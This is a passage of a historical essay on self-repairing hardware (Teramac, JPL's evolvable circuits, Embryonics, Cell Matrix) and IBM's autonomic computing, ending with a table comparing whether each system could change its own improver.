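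Korkin's design spread the cube over 72 Xilinx chips from the same family as Thompson's and updated all the cells at once, at up to 152 billion updates a second. The chips also carried out crossover and mutation, while an ordinary PC chose the parents. De Garis and colleagues promised to evolve a module in about a second. By their own figures, the largest searches would take about 5.5 seconds, still about 750 times as fast as the CAM-8.

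The planned size of the brain changed several times. In 1993, the aim was a billion neurons by 2001. By the end of 1998, the limit was 32,768 modules with up to 1,152 neurons each, or just under 40 million neurons. De Garis and Korkin gave a figure of 75 million in 2000. Each figure was either the machine's memory capacity or de Garis's hope for it, not the size of a brain that anyone had evolved and connected.

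The modules in the 1998 description came from software simulations. One computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It got 240 of 256 output bits right after about 20 generations, and a perfect score was impossible because signals take time to cross the cube. Another had to output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros, and did so perfectly after about 150 generations. The most impressive module responded more strongly to a line moving down a grid than to random dots, as some cells in a cat's visual system do. De Garis and colleagues did not know how it worked and expected hardly anyone to care once there were millions of modules.

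These results show that a search could make the cells do simple jobs. They do not show whether thousands of such modules would work together, which the project depended on.

### The people in the loop

The machine could evolve a module, but a person first had to decide what the module should do. De Garis and colleagues estimated that a person would need half an hour to choose a module's inputs, target output, score and connections to other modules. For 32,000 modules, that is 16,000 hours, or two years of work for four people. A brain with a million modules would need 120 people, plus managers to coordinate them.

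Evolving 32,000 modules on the CAM-8 would have taken about 36,800 hours of machine time, more than twice as long as the human work. The new machine would have taken about nine hours at one second per module, or about 49 hours at 5.5 seconds. Making it even faster would have hardly changed when the brain was finished. De Garis and colleagues predicted that the bottleneck would become "human creativity lag".

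Half an hour per module was also optimistic because it left no time for failures, and de Garis and colleagues warn that some modules do not evolve as their designers want. People still had to design the brain's overall architecture. The researchers expected this to be their biggest challenge, and evolving modules did not help with it.

The brain was meant to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors, which the team chose partly because it would attract media attention. Testing was again a problem, because trying every candidate on a mechanical kitten would have been far too slow. The team therefore planned to evolve the movement modules with a commercial program that simulated the robot's body. De Garis and colleagues admit that this partly defeated the purpose of building such fast hardware, but they expected movement to need only a small share of the modules.

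### The end at Starlab

In February 2000, de Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. The main source for what happened next is his own account, which Broderick (2002) reproduced on a mailing list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*.

According to de Garis, the machine arrived in the summer of 2000, but the building had inadequate air conditioning, and switching the machine on often cut off the power. It worked properly after Starlab moved to a larger building. By then, he thought, the chief executive had decided that the machine was a dud, and Starlab did not pay the machine's designer in full. The designer, who had internet access to it for updates, eventually switched it off. De Garis hoped that a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001.

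De Garis's account is one side of a dispute about money. He had invested $100,000 of his own in Starlab, and he writes that he feels bitter towards both men. The account contains at least one mistake. He dates the move to the larger building to November 2001, which was after the bankruptcy, and probably meant November 2000.

De Garis says he saw the machine run for only about a month, and that it did evolve modules in a few seconds. His account agrees with the 5.5 seconds calculated from the published figures, but it is not a published measurement. He mentions no working brain. Of the four machines Genobyte had built, he thought the one in Japan and the two in Europe were probably sitting unused, and he guessed that the designer, who had kept the fourth, might be playing with it. By the summer of 2002 he was at a university in Utah, looking for money to build a second generation. He consoled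 himself that chips were improving so fast that he would have had to replace the machine every five years anyway.

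## Hardware that works around its own faults

Higuchi's group corrected small errors in chips that already nearly worked. Other researchers wanted hardware that would keep working after whole parts had failed, in the factory or years later on a spacecraft. Such a machine needs spare parts, a way to find broken parts, and a way to move their work to the spares. For Hewlett-Packard's Teramac, a separate workstation found the broken parts and reassigned their work. NASA's transistor arrays needed only a small processor beside the chip. In Embryonics, a Swiss project, every cell held the full plan of the circuit. In the Cell Matrix, an American design, any cell could rewrite its neighbours.

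### Teramac's 220,000 defects

Teramac consisted of 864 identical FPGAs that Hewlett-Packard designed for it. About 256 did the logic, in 65,536 six-input lookup tables, and the rest only carried signals. *A Defect-Tolerant Computer Architecture* (Heath, Kuekes and colleagues, 1998) explains that the company deliberately used defective parts to save money. Only 217 of the FPGAs were free of defects, and the others cost nothing because the factory would normally have thrown them away. About 3% of the machine's wires, switches and tables were defective (220,000 of 7,670,000), and any one of those defects could have stopped a conventional computer.

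To find the faults, the workstation loaded test circuits that generated long, predictable strings of bits and sent them around the machine by many paths. If a string arrived intact, everything on its path was probably good. If it didn't, the workstation tested the same parts in other combinations.

Suppose nine parts form a 3 by 3 grid, and each test uses one row or one column. If only row 2 and column 3 fail, the bad part is where they cross. If the top-left and centre parts are both bad, rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 fail, leaving four suspects. Row 3 passed, so its parts are good, and the program can test each suspect together with them. The path each test takes through the parts has to be short, or too few tests will pass. If 3% of parts are bad and they are scattered at random, a path through ten parts has a 74% chance of avoiding them all, while a path through a hundred has only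 a 5% chance.

The workstation recorded the bad parts in a database, and the compiler laid out each new circuit without them. Teramac had far more wiring than its circuits needed, which made this easier. In a network shaped like a simple tree, one broken link cuts off a whole branch. Teramac's "fat tree" had many parallel links at every branching point, so the compiler nearly always had another route. Heath and colleagues estimate that the machine could have worked with up to half of its wires defective. Switches that stuck closed were worse than switches that stuck open, because one stuck closed disabled an entire row or column of connected gates.

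Despite its defects, Teramac ran some tasks 100 times as fast as a high-end workstation, and it carried out a trillion gate operations a second when matching DNA strings. That speed came from tens of thousands of tables working in parallel at only 1 MHz. Nobody built a perfect Teramac, so we can't say how much the defects reduced its performance. Heath and colleagues concede that the approach could not yet compete with ordinary chips, because so much of the machine went unused. They hoped it would suit future computers assembled chemically from molecules, where defects would be unavoidable. The time needed to find the defects grew only in proportion to the size of the machine, which was encouraging for this purpose.

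The workstation did Teramac's initial testing, although *Physics World*'s 1998 headline, "Computer heal thyself", suggested self-repair. Heath and colleagues thought such a machine could in principle test itself. Even then, some parts would have to be perfect, including the clock wires and the wires that carry results out. These took up about 7% of the area of each FPGA. Teramac also couldn't recover from an error mid-calculation. If someone cut a set of wires, it could resume work with slightly less capacity, but only after it was reconfigured.

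### Circuits re-evolved in the heat

Nobody can connect a workstation to a distant spacecraft, so Adrian Stoica and his colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put a genetic algorithm on a small signal-processing board next to the chip it had to repair. The chip was a *field-programmable transistor array*, in which the configuration bits connect individual transistors instead of ready-made logic cells. The early 2000s version had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches. The genetic algorithm could set the switches partly open, so that they acted as resistors.

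In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues evolved three circuits at room temperature. They then blew hot air at the chip until each circuit stopped working properly, and ran the genetic algorithm again at that temperature.

The first circuit, a rectifier, had to follow one half of a wave and stay flat during the other half. It failed at 280 °C, and the search found a replacement with an error score of about 6,000 (lower is better). The original scored about 4,500 at room temperature, and random circuits averaged 100,000. The search also found a working replacement for an amplifier that failed at 245 °C.

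The third circuit, a filter, recovered only partly. It had to pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz one. The measurements, converted from decibels, give each tone's output strength as a multiple of its input strength.

| Filter | 1 kHz tone | 10 kHz tone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original at 27 °C | 1.52 | 0.28 | 5.4 |
| Original at 230 °C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Re-evolved at 230 °C | 1.14 | 0.52 | 2.2 |

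The new filter restored most of the wanted tone, but it also let through nearly twice as much of the unwanted tone as the original had at room temperature.

Many of the tests took less than 2 milliseconds per candidate, so 100 candidates over 100 generations took about 20 seconds. Keymeulen and colleagues give that as the usual length of a run on their system, not as a measured repair time for these three circuits. Above 280 °C no repair was possible, because the switches acted as fixed resistors whatever their control voltage, so the search could not change the circuit. The researchers also note that a circuit that works at a given temperature may not work there for long.

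Radiation damages transistors more gradually. *Evolutionary recovery of electronic circuits from radiation induced faults* (Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues, 2004) describes circuits exposed to an electron beam. Several degraded or failed before the total dose reached 100 kilorads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Evolutionary search recovered them in tests that went up to 350 kilorads, and some of the new circuits used damaged transistors. *Circuit recovery under gamma ray radiation* (Stoica, Wang and colleagues, 2005) repeats the experiment with gamma rays from cobalt-60. Circuits degraded or failed before 200 kilorads, and re-evolution kept several functions working beyond 250 kilorads.

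The heat experiments heated the chip but kept the board running the genetic algorithm at room temperature. On Venus, the board would be as hot as the chip. In *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, Kumar (2005) says the one remaining problem is that the processor controlling the repair cannot itself degrade substantially. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2006) later ran a newer analogue array and its controller together at temperatures from 120 °C down to −180 °C. That is a fairer test, but its upper limit is far below the 280 °C of the earlier one. Ordinary design can cover a similar range without any search. The University of Arkansas' *Researchers Design Electronic Amplifier Capable of Functioning in Extreme Temperatures* reports that engineers there built an amplifier that worked from −180 °C to 125 °C.

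JPL had also looked for ways to prepare for faults. *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2000) compared two methods. The first injected expected faults during evolution and rewarded the circuits that coped. The second evolved circuits normally and kept the whole population. When a fault occurred, the researchers looked for a member that still worked and continued evolving from there. For the same fault tolerance, the second method produced better circuits in less computing time. Thompson's final population had provided a similar reserve when he moved it to another part of his chip.

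### One repair in a row of cells

Daniel Mange's Embryonics project, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, used no search. Its demonstration circuit, the BioWatch, counted minutes and seconds in a row of four cells, one for each digit. Two cells counted to six and two to ten. The cells were physically identical, and each stored the instructions for all four positions, much as a liver cell carries the genes for muscle.

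Each cell computed its coordinate by adding 1 to the number it received from the cell on its left, then ran the part of the program for that coordinate. Four spare cells were to the right of the working ones. Sipper and colleagues, from the same laboratory, show what happens when the third cell fails.

| Physical cell | Before the fault | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinate 1, counts to six | Coordinate 1, counts to six |
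| 2 | Coordinate 2, counts to ten | Coordinate 2, counts to ten |
| 3 | Coordinate 3, counts to six | Bypassed |
| 4 | Coordinate 4, counts to ten | Coordinate 3, counts to six |
| 5 | Spare | Coordinate 4, counts to ten |
| 6 to 8 | Spare | Spare |

The number 2 now goes past the dead cell to the fourth cell, which adds 1, gets 3, and starts counting to six instead of ten. The first spare gets 4 and takes over the fourth cell's old job. No cell has to search for a solution or copy instructions from elsewhere, so nothing outside the row has to plan the repair.

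The row can survive four such failures, but a fifth leaves only three cells. Tolerating failures this way takes extra memory, because all eight cells store the complete program while each working cell runs only a part of it. A longer program would make every cell larger, including the spares.

The repair restores the counters but loses the time they showed. Sipper and colleagues write that preserving it would take additional cells. They don't describe how this row would detect a failed cell, which is a large omission for hardware meant to repair itself.

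The project later divided each cell into smaller units called molecules. A spare molecule could then replace a broken one, so a small fault did not put the whole cell out of use. *Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* reports that this made better use of the chip's area.

In the demonstration version, each cell was an Actel FPGA in a small plastic box. That type of FPGA can be configured only once, so a cell's wiring stayed fixed, and it changed its role by running a different part of its program. Large chips made of such cells were only planned.

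### Cells that rewrite their neighbours

The BioWatch could reassign its cells but could not give them a new plan. Nicholas Macias and Lisa Durbeck removed that restriction in the Cell Matrix, which they developed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In its flat form, each cell exchanges signals with four neighbours. On each side, the cell has one input and one output for data, and another input and output for control. It also stores a table that gives the values of all eight outputs for each of the 16 possible combinations of data inputs, which takes 16 × 8 = 128 bits.

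In data mode, a cell looks up its data inputs in the table and sets its outputs accordingly, like a lookup table in an FPGA. If a neighbour sends a 1 on its control wire, the cell switches to control mode. On each clock tick, it takes one new bit for its table from that neighbour's data wire and sends one old bit back. After 128 ticks, the neighbour has replaced the whole table and received a copy of the old one. When the control signal returns to 0, the cell goes back to data mode and uses the new table.

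A cell's control outputs come from its own table, so it can rewrite a neighbour as part of its normal operation, and no separate circuit has to load the configuration. For example, suppose a small working circuit has to set up a cell Z, and a blank cell Y lies between them, just west of Z.

1. The circuit sends Y a control signal and 128 bits. The new table makes Y a relay. Y's data output to Z copies the data that Y receives from the west, and its control output to Z copies the data that Y receives from the north. Only 16 of the 128 bits have to be 1.
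2. The circuit switches off the control signal, and Y starts relaying.
3. The circuit sends a 1 to Y from the north, which puts Z in control mode. It then sends Z's 128 bits through Y from the west.
4. The circuit changes the northern signal to 0, and Z starts working by its new table.

The procedure takes 256 ticks plus switching time. Z could become another relay and extend the circuit's reach. Several circuits could also build in different places at once, so a larger array need not take longer to configure.

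A circuit can use the same mechanism to avoid faulty cells. It can write a test table into a neighbouring cell, read it back, try the cell's outputs and build only where the cells pass. Macias and Durbeck described circuits that did this as they spread across a damaged array. However, if a broken cell's control output sticks at 1, it permanently holds a healthy neighbour in control mode and so disables that cell too.

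"No outside controller" also needs qualification. The array needs power and a clock, and someone has to write the first working circuit into a blank array through its edge. A person must also write the building instructions that this circuit follows.

Macias and Durbeck's company offered a small array of 8 by 8 cells that ran inside an ordinary FPGA, and they demonstrated larger arrays in simulation. The machines they planned remained designs, because they needed enormous numbers of cells, which the two hoped nanotechnology would supply. Conventional chips also suited the idea poorly, because each cell needs 128 bits of memory even if it only passes a signal along.

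Xilinx sold a more limited form of self-rewriting. Its Virtex-II FPGAs, which appeared around 2001, had an internal configuration port that let a circuit in one part of the chip reload another part while the rest kept running. The circuit driving the port had to stay intact during the change, so in practice designers kept a fixed region for it. Because Xilinx no longer fully documented its configuration bits, such a circuit usually loaded configuration files that engineers had prepared rather than creating new ones.

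### Restoring a function and finding a better one

Repair and improvement can use the same search algorithm. JPL used a genetic algorithm to design the rectifier at 27 °C and to repair it at 280 °C, with the same fitness function. The function measured how far the output was from a waveform the engineers had specified, so a perfect repair would have produced exactly that waveform. A search for a better rectifier would have needed a different score, such as one that also rewarded low power consumption.

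Repair is also easier because a working design already exists. In *Scalable FPGA Refurbishment Using Netlist-driven Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ashraf and DeMara (2013) used the record of the original circuit to limit which parts of an FPGA the search could change, which shortened the strings it had to evolve by up to 98.1%. In simulated tests on a circuit of 1,252 lookup tables, far larger than anything Thompson evolved, the search repaired faults in 633 generations on average. Such a record helps much less in a search for a circuit that does something new.

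*Quo Vadis Evolvable Hardware?* nevertheless treats self-repair as a step towards computers that might one day advance from Intel's 8086 processor to its successor, the 80286, without a human engineer. The BioWatch gives little support to that hope, because however often its cells change places, the row still counts minutes and seconds as its designers specified. To improve itself, a machine would have to change its design and then find out whether the new design was better.

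In the Cell Matrix, a circuit could in principle rewrite the circuit that built it, so a change could reach the improver. None of the other three designs permits this. But the mechanism contains no evaluator, so it can write a worse table as easily as a better one. Macias and Durbeck's tests could detect broken cells, but they didn't measure whether one design for the builder was better than another.

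A long-lived machine that did improve itself would need to keep the part that makes the improvements working, and repair could do that. But repair would at most restore that part's former ability, and JPL's rectifier and filter did not quite regain theirs.

### Spacecraft and chips in 2025 and 2026

Spacecraft engineers still rely mainly on parts that withstand radiation, with spares for those that fail. The trade newsletter How2Power (2026) describes a new Texas Instruments satellite power-supply design that uses chips rated at 50 kilorads for low Earth orbit. For critical circuits, engineers often build three copies and use the majority output, so that an error in one copy doesn't affect the result.

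In space, a charged particle can flip a bit in an FPGA's configuration and so change the circuit. The usual remedy is *scrubbing*, in which a controller keeps checking the configuration and rewriting wrong bits, in some designs through the chip's internal port. Scrubbing can't fix a burnt-out transistor, which would require a different layout. Using a genetic algorithm to evolve a new circuit in flight has not become standard practice. Nobody would have examined the resulting configuration, whereas scrubbing can restore one that engineers tested on the ground.

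People on the ground still do some of the repairs. In November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data because a memory chip had failed. Engineers at JPL worked out which part of the memory was bad, divided the affected code into pieces and sent instructions to store them elsewhere. Readable data returned in April 2024. The engineers did what Teramac's workstation did, finding the faults and working around them, but from more than 22 light-hours away.

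Teramac's approach has been most successful in ordinary computers. Memory chips have spare rows that replace defective ones, and the controller in a solid-state drive keeps a list of bad blocks and avoids them. Chip makers also sell processors with faulty cores switched off. Cerebras goes furthest. Its AI processor takes up most of a silicon wafer, an area so large that some defects are certain. The current version has about 900,000 active cores, plus spare cores and extra connections that let the company route around the bad ones.

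## IBM's programme for self-managing computers

By 2001, many companies depended on hundreds of machines from different makers, and people had to keep them all working together. That March, in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering, IBM's head of research, Paul Horn, proposed *autonomic computing* as a solution. Computer systems would manage themselves according to goals that people set. According to eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing*, he chose an October conference of technology executives in Arizona for the public launch and was also to issue a manifesto there.

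### Horn's argument from complexity

In IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, Horn argued that complexity had replaced the speed and price of computers as the industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments contained more than 30 million lines of code written by over 4,000 programmers. American companies had hundreds of thousands of unfilled computing jobs, and Horn expected demand for skilled workers to more than double in six years. He cited estimates that supporting a billion people and millions of businesses on the internet would take over 200 million such workers, close to the population of the United States.

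He compared this with the telephone network of the 1920s, when automatic switching let AT&T handle more calls without running out of human operators. The name came from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort.

The figure of 200 million works better as an argument for automation than as a forecast, because it is based on the assumption that each new user will need about as much support as earlier users did. IBM also had a commercial interest in automation. It hoped to sell computing as a utility, like electricity, and Horn wrote that such services could not spread until systems needed less human attention.

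Most of the manifesto is about systems that adjust themselves, but Horn also wanted some of the adjusting rules to improve. He expected systems to repair themselves by following experts' rules at first and later to discover new ones. He listed, as one of the unsolved problems, how to create algorithms that use past experience to improve their own rules, and so would change the part of the system that makes the improvements.

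### Four aims and one loop

Horn listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system, which IBM soon reduced to four. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) compares these four with the practice of the time.

| Aim | How people managed in 2003 | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-configuration | Experts could take months to merge two systems | Set itself up from a statement of what the business wants |
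| Self-optimisation | Administrators set hundreds of interacting parameters by hand | Keep experimenting with its own parameters |
| Self-healing | Programmers could take weeks to trace a serious fault | Find the fault, install a known patch and retest |
| Self-protection | People decided how to respond to attacks and spreading failures | Defend itself and act on early warnings |

Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, both at IBM's Watson laboratory, proposed the same structure for all four. An *autonomic manager* looks after a *managed element*, which might be a printer, a database or an entire business. The manager repeats four steps:

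1. It monitors the element, for example by recording how long a shop's website takes to respond.
2. It analyses the measurements to see whether the element is meeting its goal and, if not, why.
3. It plans a change, such as giving the website another server.
4. It executes the plan and goes back to monitoring.

All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, so engineers call the arrangement the *MAPE-K loop*, after the initials.

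Kephart and Chess illustrate self-healing with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system returns to the old version. Another component examines the log files and the dependencies between modules, identifies which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a software developer, who fixes it. The system therefore relies on a person to produce the better design, whereas the JPL researchers' genetic algorithm had to find a new circuit when the old one failed.

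Kephart and Chess also foresaw problems when many managers operate at once. Each adapts to conditions that the others keep changing, so a method that works well alone can become unstable when other managers are present. They knew of very few theoretical results on the problem.

### Dividing a database's memory

DB2, IBM's database software, shows what the loop could do in a product. A database stores data on disk in fixed-size blocks called pages and keeps copies of recently used pages in areas of memory called *buffer pools*, because reading a page from memory is thousands of times faster than reading it from a disk drive. Sorting and the cache of compiled queries also need memory, and an administrator had to decide how much to give each.

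*Making DB2 Products Self-Managing*, by Lightstone, Lohman and colleagues, describes how the developers automated this decision over several releases. They first had to make the sizes adjustable without a restart. They then added an adviser program that set almost 40 parameters from seven facts the administrator supplied about the system. In July 2006, DB2 9 added the Self-Tuning Memory Manager, which kept adjusting many of the memory settings while the database ran. A single large pool would have been simpler, but one runaway query could then have taken all the memory.

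To divide memory well, the tuner has to measure how much a pool would gain from being larger. It stores the identifying numbers of pages that the pool has recently discarded, but not their contents, so the record takes up very little space compared with the pages. If a query soon needs one of those pages, the database has to fetch it from disk, and the tuner records how long that takes. A larger pool would still have contained the page, so extra memory would have saved that time.

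The tuner does similar sums for the other uses of memory, such as the time spent recompiling queries that had dropped out of the cache. Everything is then in the same unit, time saved per page of memory, and the tuner can compare a sort with a buffer pool. (IBM's Jalapeño had weighed time saved against time spent in much the same way before it recompiled a method.)

Suppose a company has two pools of 10,000 pages each, one for management reports and one for customers' orders, and the tuner keeps a list of the last 1,000 pages discarded from each. In one minute, queries need 600 of the pages on the reports list and 100 of those on the orders list. At 5 milliseconds per disk read, another 1,000 pages would have saved 3 seconds on reports and half a second on orders. The tuner therefore moves 1,000 pages from orders to reports and measures again. The later rows assume that, after each move,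 another 1,000 pages would save less time on reports and more on orders.

| Reports pool | Orders pool | Saved per minute by 1,000 more pages for reports | Saved per minute by 1,000 more pages for orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 11,000 | 9,000 | 2.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 12,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 13,000 | 7,000 | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 14,000 | 6,000 | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |

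The first move saves the reports 3.0 seconds and adds 0.7 seconds to the orders' waiting, which is the time they would now save by getting the pages back. The first three moves together save 4.1 seconds of waiting per minute. The fourth adds 0.2 seconds, but the tuner can't predict this. At 13,000 and 7,000 pages, the reports still appear to need memory slightly more, so a simple tuner moves another 1,000 pages. The orders then need those pages more, so the tuner moves them back and repeats the cycle indefinitely. Each move also removes useful pages from memory.

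One remedy is to make each move proportional to the difference. A tuner that shifts 400 pages for every second of difference would move 1,000 pages in the first round but 40 when the pools hold 13,000 and 7,000 pages. DB2's developers used control theory, the mathematics of feedback devices such as thermostats, to choose the size of each move. They also limited how much a pool could change at once, and varied the time between adjustments from half a minute to ten minutes, because a short sample of a noisy workload can lead the tuner to move pages the wrong way.

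Adam Storm and the other developers of the memory manager reported in 2006 that it had tuned memory as well as expert administrators in many experiments. These covered short transactions, long analytical queries and mixtures of the two. In one test they deleted an index that a set of queries depended on, which made the queries several times slower. The memory manager then cut their average time by more than half by redistributing memory. An administrator could have done the same, but would first have had to notice the problem.

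Matching an expert is a better result than beating the default settings, since a large gain over the defaults may only mean that the defaults were poor. But the tests came from the tuner's own developers. Lightstone and his co-authors, who include Storm, warn that standard benchmarks are far steadier than real workloads, so success on them isn't enough. I think this steadiness matters a great deal here, because the tuner's main difficulty is telling a lasting change from noise.

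### What people still supplied

The tuner could resize only the memory areas its developers had listed. IBM's *Self-tuning memory overview*, from the documentation of a later version, lists buffer pools, locking memory, the cache of compiled queries and sort memory. People also wrote the loop's code and chose time saved as the quantity to maximise. Dividing memory better made the database faster but did not change the tuner's method.

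In the example, the tuner counted every second of waiting equally, so it took 3,000 pages from customers' orders to speed up management reports. A company that cares more about its customers has to overrule it, for instance by fixing the size of the orders pool. Lightstone and colleagues made it a principle that an autonomic feature should never undo an administrator's deliberate choice, partly because people, unlike a single component, can see the whole system. They also insisted on an off switch. These rules make the system easier to trust, but they leave a person's bad choices in place.

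IBM's researchers tried to let people state such preferences directly, as a *utility function* that gives the value of each level of service. *Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2011), the slides for a conference keynote, describes Unity, a prototype data centre that worked this way. Suppose it has four servers and two applications. With one, two or three servers, the first application would earn 10, 16 or 18 dollars a minute, and the second 8, 13 or 17. Each application's manager calculates its own figures from the current demand, and a central program picks the division with the highest total. Here it would give each application two servers, for a total of 29 dollars a minute, because the uneven splits would earn only 26 or 27.

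Someone still has to write the function correctly. Kephart and Chess warned that self-management would reduce human errors in general but greatly magnify the consequences of an error in the goals. Such errors would also be hard to trace, because a policy affects the system only indirectly.

One part of the DB2 project came closer to changing its own improver. Before running a query, DB2's optimiser compares possible plans by estimating how many rows each step will produce. LEO, a learning version of the optimiser, counted the actual rows and stored a correction. If the optimiser expected 100 rows and got 5,000, it would multiply similar estimates by 50 in future. The stored corrections therefore influenced how LEO chose later plans. However, the correction method stayed fixed, and once the estimates match the data, it can gain nothing more until the data change.

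### Adoption and the argument over the label

IBM reviewed DB2's self-managing features in the winter of 2005–06, too early to include the memory manager. More than a dozen independent consultants rated eleven features and gave the highest marks to three that were trivially easy to use. The review also found that customers used a feature 20 times less often if they had to invoke it than if it was on by default. The customers who most needed help tended not to know the features existed, and the experts who knew about them needed them least. Lightstone and colleagues also admit that developers sometimes build a complex adaptive system where a few simple rules would have been enough, because they enjoy building such systems so much.

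That admission supports the common criticism that "autonomic computing" was a new name for ordinary automation. IBM Research's 2005 conference talk *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* included a slide of descriptions collected from the web, among them "not a product", "shipping now", "years off" and "something hp does already". DB2 is also evidence for the critics, because its project began in early 2000, before Horn announced the idea.

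In IBM's manifesto, Horn said the new idea was self-management across a whole network of different systems, since automating the parts separately would leave people to manage the connections between them. He conceded that some aspects of self-management already existed. Internet routing needed little human direction, and mainframes diagnosed many of their own faults and worked 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year.

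By that standard, the programme fell short. After ten years, Kephart counted over 8,000 papers and 200 patents, but few prototypes that handled several of the four aims at once. Work on benchmarks for self-configuration, self-healing and self-protection had mostly stalled, so researchers in those areas had no agreed way to show progress. Papers on how people interact with autonomic systems had never been common and became "extinct in 2006". He still considered the field alive and well. The papers are evidence that the label attracted researchers, but not that companies' computers had begun to manage themselves.

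### From company data centres to the cloud

Kephart also noted that IBM had not anticipated companies handing their computing over to cloud providers. Google, Amazon and Facebook could standardise their machines, which removed much of the variety that Horn had wanted software to cope with. The need for automation moved to the providers, for whom failures were more costly and more embarrassing.

Much of the control loop survives there in simpler forms. Kubernetes, a widely used system that Google released in 2014, runs applications as sets of identical copies. An engineer specifies the number of copies, and Kubernetes replaces any that fail. It can also set the number by a fixed formula, multiplying the current number by the measured load and dividing by the target load. If four copies are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, it raises the number to 4 × 90/60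 = 6. To avoid oscillating, it normally makes no change when the load is within about 10% of the target. Engineers set the target and wrote the formula, as they did for DB2.

### Language-model agents in the loop

Fixed rules cope badly with faults that nobody anticipated. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, a title borrowed from Kephart and Chess, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models could do better. They used Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of small cooperating programs running on Kubernetes, and gave each program an agent consisting of a planner and an executor. The planner, a language model, writes commands to inspect or change the program, and the executor runs them and returns the results. If the goal has not been met, the planner tries again. A higher-level agent divides larger requests, such as keeping the whole shop's response time below 200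 milliseconds, into tasks for the other agents.

The researchers deliberately introduced faults and graded the agents on a five-level scale of autonomy they had devised, on which the agents reached level 3. The agents were good at detecting problems and carrying out specific instructions, but weaker at finding root causes and fixing them. Self-healing requires both of these weaker skills, and the demonstration shop used in the test is much simpler than a large company's systems.

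In 2025, IBM's researchers published a broader test, ITBench, in which agents using leading models resolved only 13.8% of the scenarios that involved restoring faulty services. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

Such an agent can change more than DB2's tuner could, because its planner can write commands that no developer listed in advance. But Zhang and colleagues used the planner's feedback to correct its plans, and did not change the language model that wrote them. In 2025, several of the same researchers described agents that explore an unfamiliar service through a series of practice tasks and keep what they learn for later tasks. These lessons can affect how an agent handles the next problem, much as LEO's corrections did. They demonstrated this with a prototype, again on Sock Shop, but the test was too small to establish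 whether the agents also became better at learning.

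## What the systems changed and what they left fixed

DB2's memory manager kept adjusting the database but never changed the method it used to do so. Most of the systems in this history had the same limitation. The table compares the main systems on four questions.

| System | What changed | What made the change | What judged it | Did the change reach the improver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Kernel routines | A code generator with hand-written templates | The programmer, in advance | No |
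| Dynamo | Busy paths in a running program | An optimiser with fixed rules | A jump count and a limit on overhead | No |
| ATLAS and FFTW | Mathematical routines | A generator and a search | Timings on the user's machine | No |
| Thompson's circuit | 1,800 configuration bits | A genetic algorithm on a PC | Voltages measured on the chip | No |
| Higuchi's clock adjustment | Delays in the clock lines | A genetic algorithm on the test equipment | Tests of each chip | No |
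| CAM-Brain Machine | Small neural networks | A genetic algorithm | Closeness to a curve that a person specified | No |
| Teramac | Which parts each circuit used | A separate workstation | Test patterns | No |
| JPL's transistor arrays | Switches between transistors | A genetic algorithm on a nearby board | Closeness to a specified output | No |
| BioWatch | Which cell did which job | A counting rule in every cell | Fault detection, which its designers left undescribed | No |
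| DB2's memory manager | Sizes of memory areas | A fixed control loop | Estimated time saved | No |
| GCC's three builds | The compiler's machine code | The compiler | A check that two builds match | Yes, once |
| Mix | The specialiser's own program | The specialiser | Nothing at run time | Yes, once |
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Copying errors, mostly from the simulator | Survival among other programs | Partly, and repeatedly |
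| OOPS | Stored programs and instruction probabilities | A search with fixed rules for sharing time | Whether a program solved the task | Partly, and repeatedly |
| Eurisko | Concepts and heuristics | Heuristics | Worth numbers, corrected by Lenat | Yes, repeatedly |
| Success-story algorithm | A table of instruction probabilities | Instructions drawn from that table | Reward per unit of time | Yes, repeatedly |
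| AutoDoG | Programs and their ways of making offspring | Those ways of making offspring | Test results and an admission rule | Yes, repeatedly |
| Cell Matrix | The tables of neighbouring cells | Any cell | Tests for broken cells only | Possible in principle |
| Gödel machine | Any of its code | A proof searcher | Proof from given axioms | Yes, but nobody fully built it |

### Fixed, changed once, or open to change

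In the first ten rows the improver never changed. Every hardware system except the Cell Matrix is in this group, probably because the circuits did jobs such as telling two tones apart or counting seconds, which don't help with designing circuits. A program that rewrites programs might be able to rewrite itself. Massalin's code generator and Dynamo were programs of that kind, but they worked only on other code.

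People did change these improvers from outside, sometimes leaving them less freedom than before. When Kajitani, Murakawa and colleagues (2003) built their genetic algorithm for clock adjustment into hardware, they found in simulation that they could fix some of its parameters in advance without losing performance. That made the method easier to use in a factory, because those parameters no longer needed tuning there.

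GCC and Mix changed their improvers once and then reached a fixed point. Jalapeño's optimising compiler, which compiled itself, belongs with them.

Of the systems in the last seven rows, the Gödel machine and the Cell Matrix never improved themselves in practice, and Tierra and OOPS could change only part of their improvers. The other three, Eurisko, the success-story algorithm and AutoDoG, could keep revising much of how they produced changes.

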